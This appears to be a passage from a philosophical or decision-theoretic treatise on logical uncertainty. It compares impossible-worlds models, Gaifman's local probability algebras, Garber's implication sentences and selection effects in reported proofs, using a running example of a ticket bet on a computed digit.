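The most liberal view of impossible worlds is that every list of sentences describes a world. Halpern and Pucella prove that the only constraint then left on credences in single sentences is that they lie between 0 and 1. The credences in A and not-A can total more than 1 if some world makes both true, or less than 1 if some world makes neither true.

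Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, gives a recipe for producing any credences one likes. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 that the digit is 7, 0.6 that it is not 7, and 0.3 that it both is and is not 7. Four worlds are enough:

| Which of the three sentences are true | Weight |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.3 |
| "The digit is 7" and "the digit is not 7" | 0.3 |
| Only "the digit is 7" | 0.3 |
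| None | 0.1 |

The weights sum to 1 and generate all three credences. A model that can represent this person's credences can represent anyone's, so it gives no reason why the buyer's credences in the ten digits should sum to 1. Elliott adds that the worlds are unnecessary here, since a list of sentences with a number beside each would convey the same thing.

He also raises the less obvious problem that the model gives the person credences in at least as many things that no sentence expresses as things that some sentence does. In probability theory, when a set has a probability, its complement usually has one too. The worlds where a sentence S is *not* true therefore get a probability. But if every list is a world, no sentence is true in exactly those worlds, because for any other sentence T there is a world where S and T are both true and another where neither is.

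The natural repair is to require "not S" to be true exactly where S isn't, and "S and T" to be true exactly where both S and T are. Every world then obeys all the propositional logic that can be written with "not" and "and". A separate "or" or "if" could still break its usual rules, but this exception helps little, since "p or q" has an equivalent in terms of "not" and "and". The buyer's run can also be written in these terms. If her worlds contained every instruction as applied at every moment of the run, the repair would make her certain of the digit.

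List's construction avoids most of this trouble. The set of sentences can be small, and the person needs credences in only some of the sets of worlds, as long as those credences could be extended to a full probability function. Sets that no sentence expresses are then only a formal device for the modeller. But List leaves the modeller to decide which candidates are tenable, so the construction gives no account of how well a person should reason.

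### If worlds must respect easy logic

Bjerring observes in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that worlds that can break any rule of logic make it easy to model people who can't manage the simplest deduction. Modeling people who reason competently but not perfectly is much harder. An obvious compromise is to admit only worlds where every easy inference holds. For instance, if "it is raining" is true in a world, then "it is raining or snowing" must be true there too.

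Skipper and Bjerring explain why this compromise fails. Suppose that B follows from A, but in some world A is true and B is not. B can be proved from A using only easy steps, and some line of that proof must be the first that is not true in that world. All the earlier lines are true there, so the world violates the easy step that leads to this line. A world that respects every easy step must therefore respect every consequence, however remote. This holds for any definition of "easy" that allows every proof to be broken into easy steps.

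In w₃, the program starts in the same state as in w₇ but ends by showing a 3, so the correct result of some instruction in between must not be true in w₃. That instruction may be no harder than adding two single digits. If such sums must be correct in every world, the nine impossible worlds are ruled out, w₇ gets all the weight, and the buyer is certain of a 7 before she starts. Limiting the length of the proofs doesn't help. If every world must contain whatever follows from its contents in a hundred steps, it must also contain whatever follows from those sentences in another hundred, and so on to the end of the run.

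Some logicians let impossible worlds break the laws of classical logic but hold them to a weaker logic. Skipper and Bjerring object that this only makes people omniscient about the weaker logic. A weaker logic may not even make the buyer less certain of the digit. Intuitionistic logic, for example, doesn't accept "A or not A" without a proof of one or the other, but it accepts every step in an ordinary calculation of a digit. A buyer who was omniscient about intuitionistic arithmetic would therefore still be certain that the digit is 7.

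### Worlds that are not obviously impossible

Jago also thinks it is a mistake to weaken the logic, and looks instead for a psychological notion of possibility. In later work, he allows worlds that are not *obviously* impossible. Roughly, a world is less obviously impossible the longer the shortest proof of a contradiction from what is true in it. This excludes a world where "it is raining" and "it is not raining" are both true, but may allow one whose contradictions take a thousand pages to derive.

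Jago accepts the consequence that some of the remaining worlds violate an easy rule, so a rational person will sometimes miss an easy step. But the line between obvious steps and the rest is vague, and he argues that we can never say definitely which easy step the person has missed. Similarly, someone who loses hairs one at a time ends up bald, though no single hair clearly makes the difference.

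This works well for the digit ticket. Suppose the description of w₃ includes the program, the general rules for its instructions and the final 3. Someone would have to carry out roughly the whole computation to derive a contradiction, so w₃ is far from obviously impossible.

The description must leave out the intermediate results, though. If it gave the contents of the machine's memory after every instruction, a complete record of the run ending in a 3 would always contain a correct state followed by an incorrect one. Checking that single step would refute the record, even if finding it took a long time. So List's worlds, which settle every sentence in the chosen set, are useful to the buyer only if that set leaves out most of the intermediate states.

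With these gaps, the ten worlds meet all four requirements, and the computation is worth 80 cents. The vague boundary is a bigger problem in other cases. Weights must total 1 over a definite set of worlds, but it may be unclear whether a world of middling difficulty belongs to that set. Different boundaries can then give different credences, and so different values for the same computation.

### Reasoning as adding sentences to worlds

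Skipper and Bjerring respond to the dilemma by putting no restrictions on impossible worlds. Instead, they build a person's competence into the changes that reasoning can bring about. The person can take up to n steps of reasoning, using a fixed set of rules. From "(A and B) and (A and B)", one step leads to "A and B" and a second leads to A. Someone who can take only one step can reach the first conclusion but not the second, and the model doesn't force them to go further.

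Reasoning for n steps replaces each impossible world with an expanded one that has the same weight. The expanded world contains the old world's sentences and some of those that follow from them within n steps. Skipper and Bjerring prove that if B follows from A in n steps, then a person with credence x in A can raise their credence in B to at least x by reasoning for n steps. For example, someone 70% sure that it will rain can become at least 70% sure that it will rain or snow. They can also become certain of any logical truth provable within n steps.

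This avoids both anarchy and omniscience, but it doesn't give the buyer what she needs. Suppose that the program and its rules are true in all ten worlds, that n is large enough for the whole run, and that the digit is 7. After the run, "the digit is 7" can appear in every world, since it follows from the program, and her credence in a 7 rises to 1. But worlds only gain sentences, so "the digit is 3" is still true in w₃, and her credence in a 3 is still 0.1. The same is true of the other eight wrong digits, so her credences in the ten digits total 1.9.

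The martingale property also fails, because reasoning in this model can raise the credence in a sentence but never lower it. A buyer who knew this would expect her credence in a 7 to rise or stay the same, which is reason enough to raise it now.

The problem has two causes. First, the model extends w₃ by what actually follows from the program, which includes the 7. The buyer can be unsure what the run will show only if it shows different things in different worlds, and in w₃ it has to show a 3. Second, refuted worlds keep their weight. If she instead removed every world that disagreed with the screen and scaled up the weights of the rest, the value theorem would hold again. The step limit could then describe how much she can compute in the time she has.

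Franz Berto and Jago object that Skipper and Bjerring's model describes what people can infer, not what they should. Skipper and Bjerring doubt that a formal theory should require particular inferences, since someone who made every inference within reach would fill their mind with trivialities. Calculating expected value could identify the inferences worth making, but it would require probabilities for the results of reasoning, which the model doesn't supply.

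### What a ticket pays where arithmetic fails

To calculate expected utility, the buyer needs to know what each act is worth in each world. In w₃ the digit isn't 7, so the ticket pays nothing and she loses $2. This calculation assumes that the rest of arithmetic still works in w₃. Without that assumption, there might be a world where the ticket costs $2 and pays $10 but doesn't leave her $8 better off.

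The sensible reply is that the buyer does her arithmetic outside the worlds. She uses ordinary arithmetic to value the outcome "receive $10 for a ticket that cost $2", and the impossible world only has to determine which outcome she gets. This works for the digit ticket because she has no doubts about subtraction. It works less well when the uncertainty is about the payoff itself, as when someone knows how a bonus is calculated but hasn't worked out the amount. The impossible world must then contain an amount that disagrees with the formula.

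Contradictory worlds cause a worse problem. Suppose a buyer's worlds are as follows:

| | Weight | Is "the digit is 7" true? | Is "the digit is not 7" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Second | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Third | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |

Her credence in a 7 is 0.3, so a ticket that pays $10 on a 7 seems to be worth $3. But that ticket is equivalent to a sure $10 minus a ticket that pays $10 if the digit is *not* 7. Her credence that it is not 7 is 0.9, so the second ticket is worth $9, which leaves only $1 for the first. At a price of $2, she will buy the first ticket or turn it down depending on how the seller describes it. Her credences don't determine what the ticket pays in the third world, so someone has to stipulate it. The expectation is then an ordinary sum, and the third requirement is met.

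The second requirement can fail in the same way if, in some world, a result and its negation are both true or neither is. Suppose someone offers the buyer an unconditional dollar and a free look at whether an irrelevant sentence S is true. S is true in worlds with a total weight of 0.5, and "not S" is true in worlds with a total weight of 0.3. In the remaining worlds, neither is true. If she adds up her expected payoff over the two findings, she gets 0.5 × $1 + 0.3 × $1, or 80 cents, so looking seems to cost her 20 cents. If both were true in the remaining worlds, she would count those worlds twice and get $1.20, so looking would seem to be worth 20 cents.

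She can avoid these mistakes by counting "neither" or "both" as a separate finding. The theorem can therefore hold even with contradictory worlds, but only if the findings are sets of worlds that don't overlap or leave gaps. This condition is easy to meet for a computation because, although she can imagine the machine printing a wrong digit, she has no reason to consider a world where it prints a 7 and also doesn't.

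### Deriving impossible worlds from choices

Anyone who uses these models has to choose which impossible worlds to include. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, derives them from the person's preferences. Suppose a person can take either $100 or a closed box, and reads on a blackboard that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and otherwise contains $200. If the digit is not 1, the box contains $200 in every logically possible world, yet a sensible person might take the $100. Someone who does so must think the box could be empty, so Lipman adds an impossible world where it is.

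Lipman gives several reasons for not starting with a larger set of worlds. Savage's method requires a person to rank every possible assignment of payoffs to worlds. To cover bets on the first 10,000 digits of √2, we would need at least 100,000 worlds, even though logic allows only one, and it seems odd to model a limited reasoner as someone with far more options to compare. Savage's method also relies on what the person would prefer after learning certain things, and with the larger set some of these would be absurd, such as that envelope *a* contains $10 more than *b*, *b* $10 more than *c*, and *c* $10 more than *a*.

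Lipman starts instead with the person's preferences after receiving each *consistent* set of information. If two sets are logically equivalent but lead to different preferences, the person hasn't recognised the equivalence, and Lipman adds worlds where one set is true and the other isn't. Lipman can then represent all these preferences as maximising expected utility over the enlarged set of worlds if a utility function can represent the preferences after each set of information, the preferences are "consistent" in Lipman's special sense, and one of two further conditions holds. The regress about deciding whether to think doesn't arise, because the probabilities only describe the person's choices and nobody has to calculate with them.

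Consistency requires transitivity. If one set of information tells a person at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, then the first must tell them at least as much as the third. Lipman notes that this excludes people with a fixed amount of time for computation, who may be able to get from the first set to the second and from the second to the third, but not from the first to the third. The buyer is one of these people. Given the state of the machine at any moment, she could work out the next few states, but she can't get from the start to the final digit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover her preferences. It does cover two extremes, people who recognise every logical equivalence and people who recognise none.

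The derived probabilities are also hard to interpret as credences. Lipman lets an act pay anything in an impossible world, as long as the payoffs fit the person's preferences. One version of the proof gives every world the same probability and uses the payoffs in the impossible worlds to fit the preferences. A buyer might turn down the ticket because she thinks a 7 is unlikely or because the ticket pays badly in some impossible world, and the representation doesn't distinguish these explanations.

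Adding impossible worlds does not guarantee that free information is worth having. Lipman shows that with enough impossible worlds, expected utility can represent even the preferences of perfect logicians who violate Savage's axioms. These include people with the preferences in Allais's example, who would sometimes refuse to learn for free which range their lottery number falls in. The added worlds contain only what several possible worlds have in common, so in some of them the number falls in neither range. The possible findings therefore don't cover every world, and Good's proof fails at the same step as in the free-dollar example.

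## Gaifman's model: probabilities that respect only short-range proofs

The impossible worlds that suit the digit ticket include the program and its final digit but leave out the machine's intermediate states. In 2004, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a model of reasoning with limited resources that can leave out those states without using worlds. It assigns probabilities only to the sentences a reasoner is working with, and those probabilities must be consistent only with proofs that use no other sentences.

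### Proofs that stay inside a set of sentences

The model starts with a finite set P of sentences. For the buyer of the digit ticket, P might contain "the digit is 0" through "the digit is 9", some combinations such as "the digit is 3 or 7", the text of the program, and the rules for its instructions. A proof counts only if every line belongs to P. A implies B within P if there is such a proof of B from A and any axioms in P. Two sentences are equivalent within P if each implies the other within P.

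Treating equivalent sentences as one item produces what Gaifman calls a local algebra. Two items in it can be joined by "and" or "or" only if P contains the sentence that joins them, whereas the ordinary algebra of statements allows any two to be joined. If P contains A and B but not "A and B", the local algebra has no item for both being true.

A probability Pr on the local algebra obeys the usual axioms as far as they apply:

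- Pr(A) is between 0 and 1, and it is 1 if A is provable within P.
- Sentences that are equivalent within P have the same probability.
- If A and B are incompatible within P, and P contains "A or B", then Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B).

Outside P, Pr is undefined. Where Hacking's axioms refer to what a person knows, these refer to what P can prove.

The proof that the digit is 7 uses sentences describing the machine's states. If P leaves those out, it contains no such proof, and the buyer may give each digit a probability of 0.1. Her ten probabilities must total 1 if P also contains the sentences that rule out the digit having two values at once, along with "0 or 1", "0, 1 or 2" and so on, up to the full list of ten. Without these additional sentences, the axioms would permit any total.

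Whether the buyer can be uncertain of the digit before the run therefore depends on which sentences go into P. If P included sentences describing every state of the machine, she would have to be certain of it. It is natural to include only the sentences she is considering, but the axioms don't require this.

### Why not limit the length of proofs?

Implication would no longer be transitive if we simply counted every proof of up to, say, 100 lines and ignored the rest. A might imply B by a proof of 60 lines, and B might imply C by another 60, while the shortest proof from A to C takes 110. A could then be equivalent to B, and B to C, without A being equivalent to C, so we couldn't merge equivalent sentences into an algebra.

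Limiting the length of proofs wouldn't leave the buyer uncertain about the result either. As with step limits on impossible worlds, a buyer who was certain about the program would have to be certain of the 7 too, because a chain of short proofs leads from one to the other.

Limiting which sentences a proof can use avoids this problem. If one proof within P leads from A to B and another from B to C, joining them gives a proof from A to C whose lines are all in P, so implication within P is transitive. The limit also bounds how long proofs need to be, because a proof never needs to repeat a line. If P has a thousand sentences, anything provable within P can be proved in at most a thousand lines.

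### When the set grows

When a reasoner thinks further, P grows into a larger set P′, which contains more proofs. Some members of P that had no proof before may now have one. Gaifman's rule is to conditionalise the old probability on them. If E is the conjunction of the members of P that have become provable, the new probability of any A in P is

Pr′(A) = Pr(A | E) = Pr(A and E) / Pr(E).

For the buyer, the larger set includes the machine's states, and "the digit is 7" becomes provable. Its probability rises from 0.1 to 1, and the probabilities of the other nine digits fall to 0. She won't read the states herself, so P′ has to represent what she and the machine can prove together.

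The rule applies only if Pr(E) and Pr(A and E) are defined and Pr(E) is above 0. If the reasoner later proves a sentence that wasn't in P, such as "A if and only if B", they can't apply the rule until they extend the old probability to that sentence. There are many ways to do that, as there were for Pettigrew's person who discovers that C means "A or B".

### Betting on whether a large number is prime

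One of Gaifman's examples concerns a quick test that computers use to find large primes. To test a number n, the computer picks a smaller number b at random and does a short calculation with n and b. If n is prime, it passes for every b. If n is composite, it passes for at most a quarter of them. The probability that a composite number passes ten independent tests is therefore at most 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million.

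People sometimes call 4⁻¹⁰ the probability of error when a number has passed. But it is the probability that the number passes if it is composite, and the person who has just seen it pass wants the probability that it is composite. For that, they need a prior probability that it is prime. Suppose the prior is 1 in 1,000, which is about the proportion of primes among numbers with 434 digits. Out of a billion such numbers, the results would be roughly these:

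| | How many | How many pass ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Composite | 999,000,000 | At most about 953 |

Fewer than 1 in 1,024 of the numbers that pass are composite, so the probability that n is prime is above 1 − 2⁻¹⁰. The possible error is about a thousand times larger than 4⁻¹⁰. With a prior of one in a million, the same ten passes would leave the probability that n is prime only slightly above a half.

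The computer chooses b at random, but if somebody has already written n down, whether n is prime is not a random event. A logically omniscient reasoner would have to give "n is prime" a prior of 0 or 1, and the tests would be pointless. In a local algebra that contains "n is prime" but no factorisation of n, the prior can be 1 in 1,000. Once the computer has chosen b, arithmetic also determines whether n will pass, so the figure of one quarter assumes the reasoner can't tell beforehand which choices of b would expose a composite number.

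This raises a problem for the rule that people should use all the available evidence, which Good's theorem was meant to support. The digits of n are available and determine whether it is prime, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid treating n as a typical number of its size. To allow for limits on deduction, Gaifman revised the rule to call for the evidence a person can use with the resources they have. For example, someone can easily see that the last digit of n is 3. Large primes can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so this raises the probability that n is prime from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400. Factoring n would give a definite answer, but if n has hundreds of digits, that may take more computation than the person can do.

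### Garber's alternative: implications as new sentences

In 1983, Garber proposed another way to be uncertain about logic, which keeps the standard axioms. He adds "A implies B" to the language as a new basic sentence. The axioms apply to it as a single unit, so it can have any probability, just like "it is raining". Garber compares the resulting theory to a hand-held calculator into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem, and he rejects the alternative of a scientific robot whose language can express everything.

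The reasoner can conditionalise on the new sentences. Without them, a person who learns that a hypothesis *h* implies *e* can only restore coherence by making the probability of *e* given *h* equal to 1. They could lower their credence in *h*, raise their credence in "*h* and *e*", or raise both, but they have no rule for choosing among these options.

To make the new sentence behave like an implication, Garber adds one condition:

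Pr(A and B and "A implies B") = Pr(A and "A implies B").

Under Garber's condition, there is no chance that A is true and implies B while B is false. Let A be the description of the program, which the buyer is certain is true. She adds ten sentences, from "A implies that the digit is 0" to "A implies that the digit is 9". Because the digits exclude one another, the condition makes her certain that at most one of these sentences is true. If she is also certain that at least one is true, her credence in each implication must equal her credence in the digit itself. For example, she can't give 0.1 to the digit being 7 and 0.02 to the program implying that it is 7. The ten implications then form an ordinary partition, so Good's theorem applies and the run is worth 80 cents.

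Garber's reasoner must still be certain of every tautology in the enlarged language, however long, whereas Gaifman's need not be certain of a tautology that has no proof within P. So if the buyer writes out the whole run in propositional logic, Garber's axioms make her certain that the digit is 7, though she may still doubt the separate sentence that the program implies it. Garber notices this oddity and offers an extra axiom to remove the doubt, which would make her omniscient about the run. His method therefore helps her only if the details of the run are left out of the language.

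The condition is also weak. Garber shows that almost every implication can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1 by constructing credences under which "A implies B" usually behaves like a statement incompatible with A. Anyone with those credences who learned that a hypothesis had a particular consequence would become sure that the hypothesis was false. The condition allows these credences, although Garber uses them only to prove that uncertainty about implications is consistent.

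Garber's purpose was to explain cases like the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, where a known fact supports a new theory. In his numerical example, *e* is already certain, and the other credences are as follows:

| | *h* implies *e* | *h* doesn't imply *e* |
|---|---|---|
| *h* is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *h* is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The scientist's credence in *h* starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, when the scientist learns that *h* implies *e*. But if we filled in the table differently, still giving *h* and the implication a credence of 0.4 each, learning the implication could move the credence in *h* to any value from 0 to 1.

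Jeffrey points out that learning that a hypothesis implies a known fact supports the hypothesis only if we thought it more likely to imply that fact if true than if false. Newton could reasonably expect a true theory of gravitation to explain the tides, so when his theory explained them, that counted in its favour. If a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, a change in light that physicists explain with general relativity, that would count against the theory. The most likely explanation would be that the theory contradicts itself and so implies everything.

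Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that Garber's solution and later ones like it have serious internal difficulties and cannot solve the problem of old evidence, which he thinks the classical theory can handle. His objection is to using the device for old evidence, and the buyer's ten implications don't depend on that use because nobody knew the digit beforehand.

### Whether the average stays the same

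In Gaifman's model, the martingale property depends on how P grows. Suppose P contains a partition E₁, E₂, …, and the reasoner is sure that further work will prove the true member and nothing else that matters. She gives probability Pr(Eᵢ) to proving Eᵢ, and if she does, her credence in A will become Pr(A | Eᵢ). If P also contains the conjunctions of A with each Eᵢ and the sentences needed to add them up, her possible new credences average to Pr(A), as they do for anyone who conditionalises on a partition. The digit ticket meets these conditions.

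Many searches for a proof may settle nothing. Suppose a mathematician has credence 0.5 in a conjecture and a free hour to look for a proof. She thinks she has a 0.2 chance of finding one, and no method that might find a disproof. If she succeeds, her credence will rise to 1. If she fails, no member of P has become provable, so the rule leaves her credence at 0.5. Her expected credence after the hour is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, although her current credence is 0.5.

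The error arises because failing to find a proof is also evidence. Of the 0.8 probability she gives to failure, 0.3 belongs to cases where the conjecture is true, so after failing her credence should be 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Her average credence after the search is then 0.5 again. To get this average, she must treat "an hour's search found no proof" as an observation and conditionalise on it, since it isn't a theorem that the larger set proves. If she doesn't, she is like the inattentive buyer with the silent program, though she still has no reason to expect the search to harm her. The danger is greater when someone else picks which theorems she sees.

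The martingale property is undefined for sentences that enter P only later. Suppose the buyer hasn't considered what the machine's first memory cell will contain halfway through the run. She has no credence today that it will contain a 1, so there is nothing for tomorrow's expected credence to equal. This doesn't affect the value of the run to her, because the ticket pays according to a sentence that was in P from the start. It would matter if she had to decide today whether to pay for the right to bet on that memory cell tomorrow.

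### Noticing a pattern in old data

Gaifman also describes changes of mind that his rule doesn't cover. In one example, Jill watches a sequence of zeros and ones that looks random to her. Then she notices that the ones fall at the prime-numbered positions (2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and so on), and her expectations change abruptly.

Suppose Jill has seen the first 30 places, with ones at the ten prime places and zeros elsewhere. She treats them as tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely at the start. Her credence that the 31st place will hold a 1 is (10 + 1)/(30 + 2), or about 0.34. Once she sees the pattern, her credence should rise to nearly 1, because 31 is prime.

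She has made no new observation. The hypothesis that the ones mark the primes wasn't in her set P, and it hasn't become provable, so Gaifman's rule gives her nothing to conditionalise on. Her old model predicted that her credence would stay at 0.34 until she saw the next place. It didn't reach 0.34 by averaging the credences she would have after noticing different patterns. Someone who had already spotted the pattern and knew she was about to could buy a $1 ticket on the next place from her for 34 cents and sell it back for nearly a dollar.

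If Jill had included the prime hypothesis from the beginning, conditionalising would have been enough. The exact sequence she saw had a probability of about one in 931 million on the coin model and was certain on the prime hypothesis. Even if she had given that hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance at the start, her credence in it after 30 places would be about 0.999. Once she notices the pattern, she can try to work out what prior she would have given the hypothesis and calculate as if she had started with it. This is a sensible repair, but she has to choose the prior after seeing how well the hypothesis fits, and she should allow for all the other patterns she might equally have noticed.

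So Good's theorem doesn't determine whether she should spend a free hour looking for patterns. She may still have good reason to do it, if patterns she noticed in the past usually predicted well. That reason comes from her track record, not from the probabilities in her local algebra.

### Why no computable prior can include every pattern

One response is that a well-designed reasoner would give every pattern some probability from the start, so it would never have to notice anything. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, show the drawback of this approach. They call a prior dogmatic to the extent that it gives probability 0 to consistent hypotheses. Conditionalising on evidence can never raise the probability of such a hypothesis above 0.

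Suppose that Jill's prior is computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of any finite stretch of zeros and ones as closely as anyone likes. The following construction, which develops an idea of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, finds a pattern that her prior leaves out:

1. Ask the program how probable a 1 is in the first place. If the answer is at most about a half, write 1. Otherwise write 0.
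2. Ask how probable a 1 is in the next place, given everything written so far, and choose in the same way.
3. Repeat for every later place.

The program's answers are approximate, so each chosen digit may have a probability slightly above one half, but we can keep it below 0.6. The first 30 digits then have a probability below 0.6³⁰, or less than one in four million, and the whole infinite sequence has probability 0. However long the real sequence matches this one, Jill will never give the next match a probability above 0.6. Yet a program can generate the sequence by running Jill's prior and choosing, at each step, the digit that comes out as less probable.

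For any pattern missed in this way, another computable prior assigns it probability 1. Jill could average that prior with her own, giving the pattern a probability of about a half. But the averaged prior is also computable, so the same construction produces a pattern that the new prior misses.

She could cover every computable pattern by averaging all the computable priors, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Gaifman and Snir prove that a prior of this kind exists, but it isn't computable itself. A program can only produce successive estimates that approach its values, with no way to compute how close the latest estimate is. Similarly, at every higher level of complexity they consider, a single prior can cover everything that the priors of that level cover, but it belongs to the next level up.

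If a program can list the rules that generate a family of computable patterns, then some computable prior gives every pattern in the family a positive probability. Jill could therefore have a prior that includes the primes, the squares and many other sequences. But any computable prior will leave out some computable patterns, which she would still have to notice.

This theorem is about uncertainty over observations. In Gaifman and Snir's framework, all the worlds agree about arithmetic, so every arithmetical truth has probability 1 and the buyer of the digit ticket would be certain of her digit. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) explain in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that if a formula of arithmetic could define such a probability for every sentence in the language, it would also define arithmetical truth, since the true sentences of arithmetic are exactly those with probability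 1. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this. Gaifman and Snir avoid the problem by calling a prior definable if a formula defines its values for simple sentences about observations, since those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these simple sentences contain almost no arithmetic, even though arithmetic was included in the language to express mathematical hypotheses. They also try basing the probabilities on what is provable instead of what is true, which yields priors that a formula can define but none that a program can compute.

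These results don't apply to Gaifman's later model because P is finite. A finite table of probabilities is always computable, and a program can check it against every proof within P. But the table has no entry for a pattern like Jill's until she thinks of it.

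## Learning only the results that someone chose to show

In Gaifman's model, as in most of the others, a reasoner who sees a proof conditionalises on the theorem. This is safe for the digit ticket because the program shows exactly one digit and the buyer trusts it, so "the digit is 7" and "the program showed a 7" are true in the same worlds. But if somebody chooses which theorem the reasoner sees, "the theorem is true" and "the theorem was shown" are different events, and she can lose money by conditionalising on the wrong one.

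### Three numbers, one of them prime

Suppose the buyer knows that exactly one of three large numbers, a, b and c, is prime, and has credence 1/3 in each. A program that has the answer, called the prover, always gives her a proof that b is composite or a proof that c is composite. It can always do this because at least one of b and c is composite. If both are, it tosses a coin to choose which proof to give.

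If she conditionalises on "b is composite", two numbers remain and her credence that a is prime rises to 1/2. The same happens if she conditionalises on "c is composite". So she can predict, before she hears anything, that her credence that a is prime will rise, which violates the martingale property.

Suppose someone offers her a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if a is prime. Before the report, she would value it at about 33 cents and decline. After the report, she values it at 50 cents and buys it. But the prover would have produced a report of this kind whichever number was prime, so a is still prime in only a third of cases. Although the report was free and its proof was valid, she pays 40 cents for a ticket worth about 33, an expected loss of about 7 cents.

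To avoid the loss, she has to conditionalise on the event that the prover gave this report. There are four possibilities:

| Prime number | Report | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | b is composite | 1/6 |
| a | c is composite | 1/6 |
| b | c is composite | 1/3 |
| c | b is composite | 1/3 |

The report "b is composite" leaves the first and last rows, which total 1/2. Her credence in a is now 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3, so she still declines the ticket on a. Her credence in c has doubled to 2/3. If the seller also offers 40-cent tickets on b and c, she can buy the one on c and expect to make about 27 cents, so the report is valuable if she uses it properly.

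If a buyer instead decides beforehand to test b, she finds with probability 2/3 that it is composite, and her credence in a *should* then rise to 1/2. Otherwise b is prime and her credence in a falls to 0, so her expected credence after the test is 1/3. She buys the ticket on a only in the first case, when it is worth 50 cents, and her expected gain from the test is about 7 cents. When she learns the same theorem as before, her credence rises by the same amount, but now she expects to profit from the test because it could have ruled out a.

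### When the theorem alone is enough

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern analyse an old puzzle with the same structure. A jailer is going to execute two of three prisoners, and prisoner a asks him to name one of the other two who will die. It can seem to a that either answer lowers his own chance of execution from 2/3 to 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern call the list of three possible survivors the "naive" space. The "sophisticated" space also includes what the jailer says, as the four rows above do.

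According to Grünwald and Halpern, conditionalising in the naive space gives the right answer exactly when the reporter is equally likely to give the report in every world where it is true. Our prover is certain to report "b is composite" if c is prime, so it would also have to be certain to report it if a is prime. A credence of 1/2 that a is prime would then be correct after "b is composite". But the prover would say "c is composite" only when b is prime, so that report should lower the probability that a is prime to 0. No reporting habit makes conditionalising on the theorem alone correct for both reports. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the naive method is safe for every possible habit only if no two possible reports can be true together, as is the case for the ten possible results of the digit computation.

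In general, if the prover reports b with probability q when it has a choice, the buyer's credence in a after that report should be q/(1 + q), which ranges from 0 to 1/2. If she has no reason to think the prover favours b over c, her average estimate of q is 1/2 and her credence in a is again 1/3. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for people who don't know how the source selects its reports.

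With more results to choose from, selection can even reverse what a report supports. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* takes up a coin that lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. Somebody who never lies tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. Starting from even odds, what we should conclude depends on how the reporter chose those three:

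| How the reporter chose | Odds that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Fixed on these three tosses beforehand | 8 to 1 |
| Picked three heads at random from however many there were | About 1.4 to 1 |
| Reported every head and no tails | 1 to 16 |

In the last case, the seven tosses the reporter left out were all tails. A mathematician who tests ten predictions of a conjecture and publishes only the three that succeeded puts readers in the same position. Even if every published result is correct, readers can't tell which way the evidence points until they know how many tests there were.

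### No answer yet

The prover always has a result to report, but a search for a proof may, at a given time, have found neither a proof nor a disproof. Many models leave out this possibility. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, describe reasoners who use an algorithm to work out what they know. The algorithm answers "Yes" if it determines that the reasoner knows a statement, "No" if it determines that the reasoner doesn't, and "?" if it can't determine either. Their logic treats "No" and "?" alike because neither answer gives the reasoner computed knowledge of the statement, but they note that one could extend the logic to distinguish the two.

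As with the mathematician's free hour, silence is evidence about a statement whenever the chance that the search succeeds depends on whether the statement is true. Suppose a buyer has credence 0.5 in a statement x and can run a program free for an hour. In that time, the program has a 0.6 chance of proving x if x is true and a 0.2 chance of disproving it if x is false.

| | Proof | Disproof | No answer yet |
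|---|---|---|---|
| x is true | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| x is false | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

After an hour of silence, her credence in x should be 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. The three findings form a partition, so Good's theorem applies to the search if she counts all of them.

A 40-cent ticket that pays $1 if x is true is worth buying now, for an expected gain of 10 cents. If she runs the program first and buys only after a proof, her expected gain is 0.3 × 60 cents, or 18 cents. If she instead keeps her credence at 0.5 when the program finds nothing, she buys in that case too. The ticket is then worth only 33 cents, so her overall expected gain falls to 14 cents. She loses half the benefit of the search but is still better off than if she had not run the program.

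In some searches, every failure adds a little information. *A Limited But Better Than Nothing Way To Assign Probabilities to Statements* describes a friend who wants to arrange some pennies in a rectangle with more than one row, which she can't do if the number of pennies is prime. Each time a possible divisor fails, she should become more confident that the number is prime. A reader discussing the example used the number 442,537. About one in 13 numbers of that size is prime, so she might start with a credence of 7.7%. Half of all numbers are even, and every large prime is odd, so finding that this one is odd doubles her credence to 15%. Ruling out 3 as a divisor raises it to 23%, ruling out 5 raises it to 29%, and ruling out 7 raises it to 34%. If she had no way to record "no divisor so far", she would stay at 7.7% until she found a divisor or had ruled out enough of them to be certain.

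### Choosing one's own computations

A reasoner who decides what to compute next is also selecting results. This does no harm if, for each computation, she has credences in all the possible results and conditionalises on the one that comes up. Her expected credence stays the same at every stage, so she can use earlier results to pick the next computation, or stop when she likes the answer. For example, she can test b, and then test c only if b is composite, without biasing herself about a.

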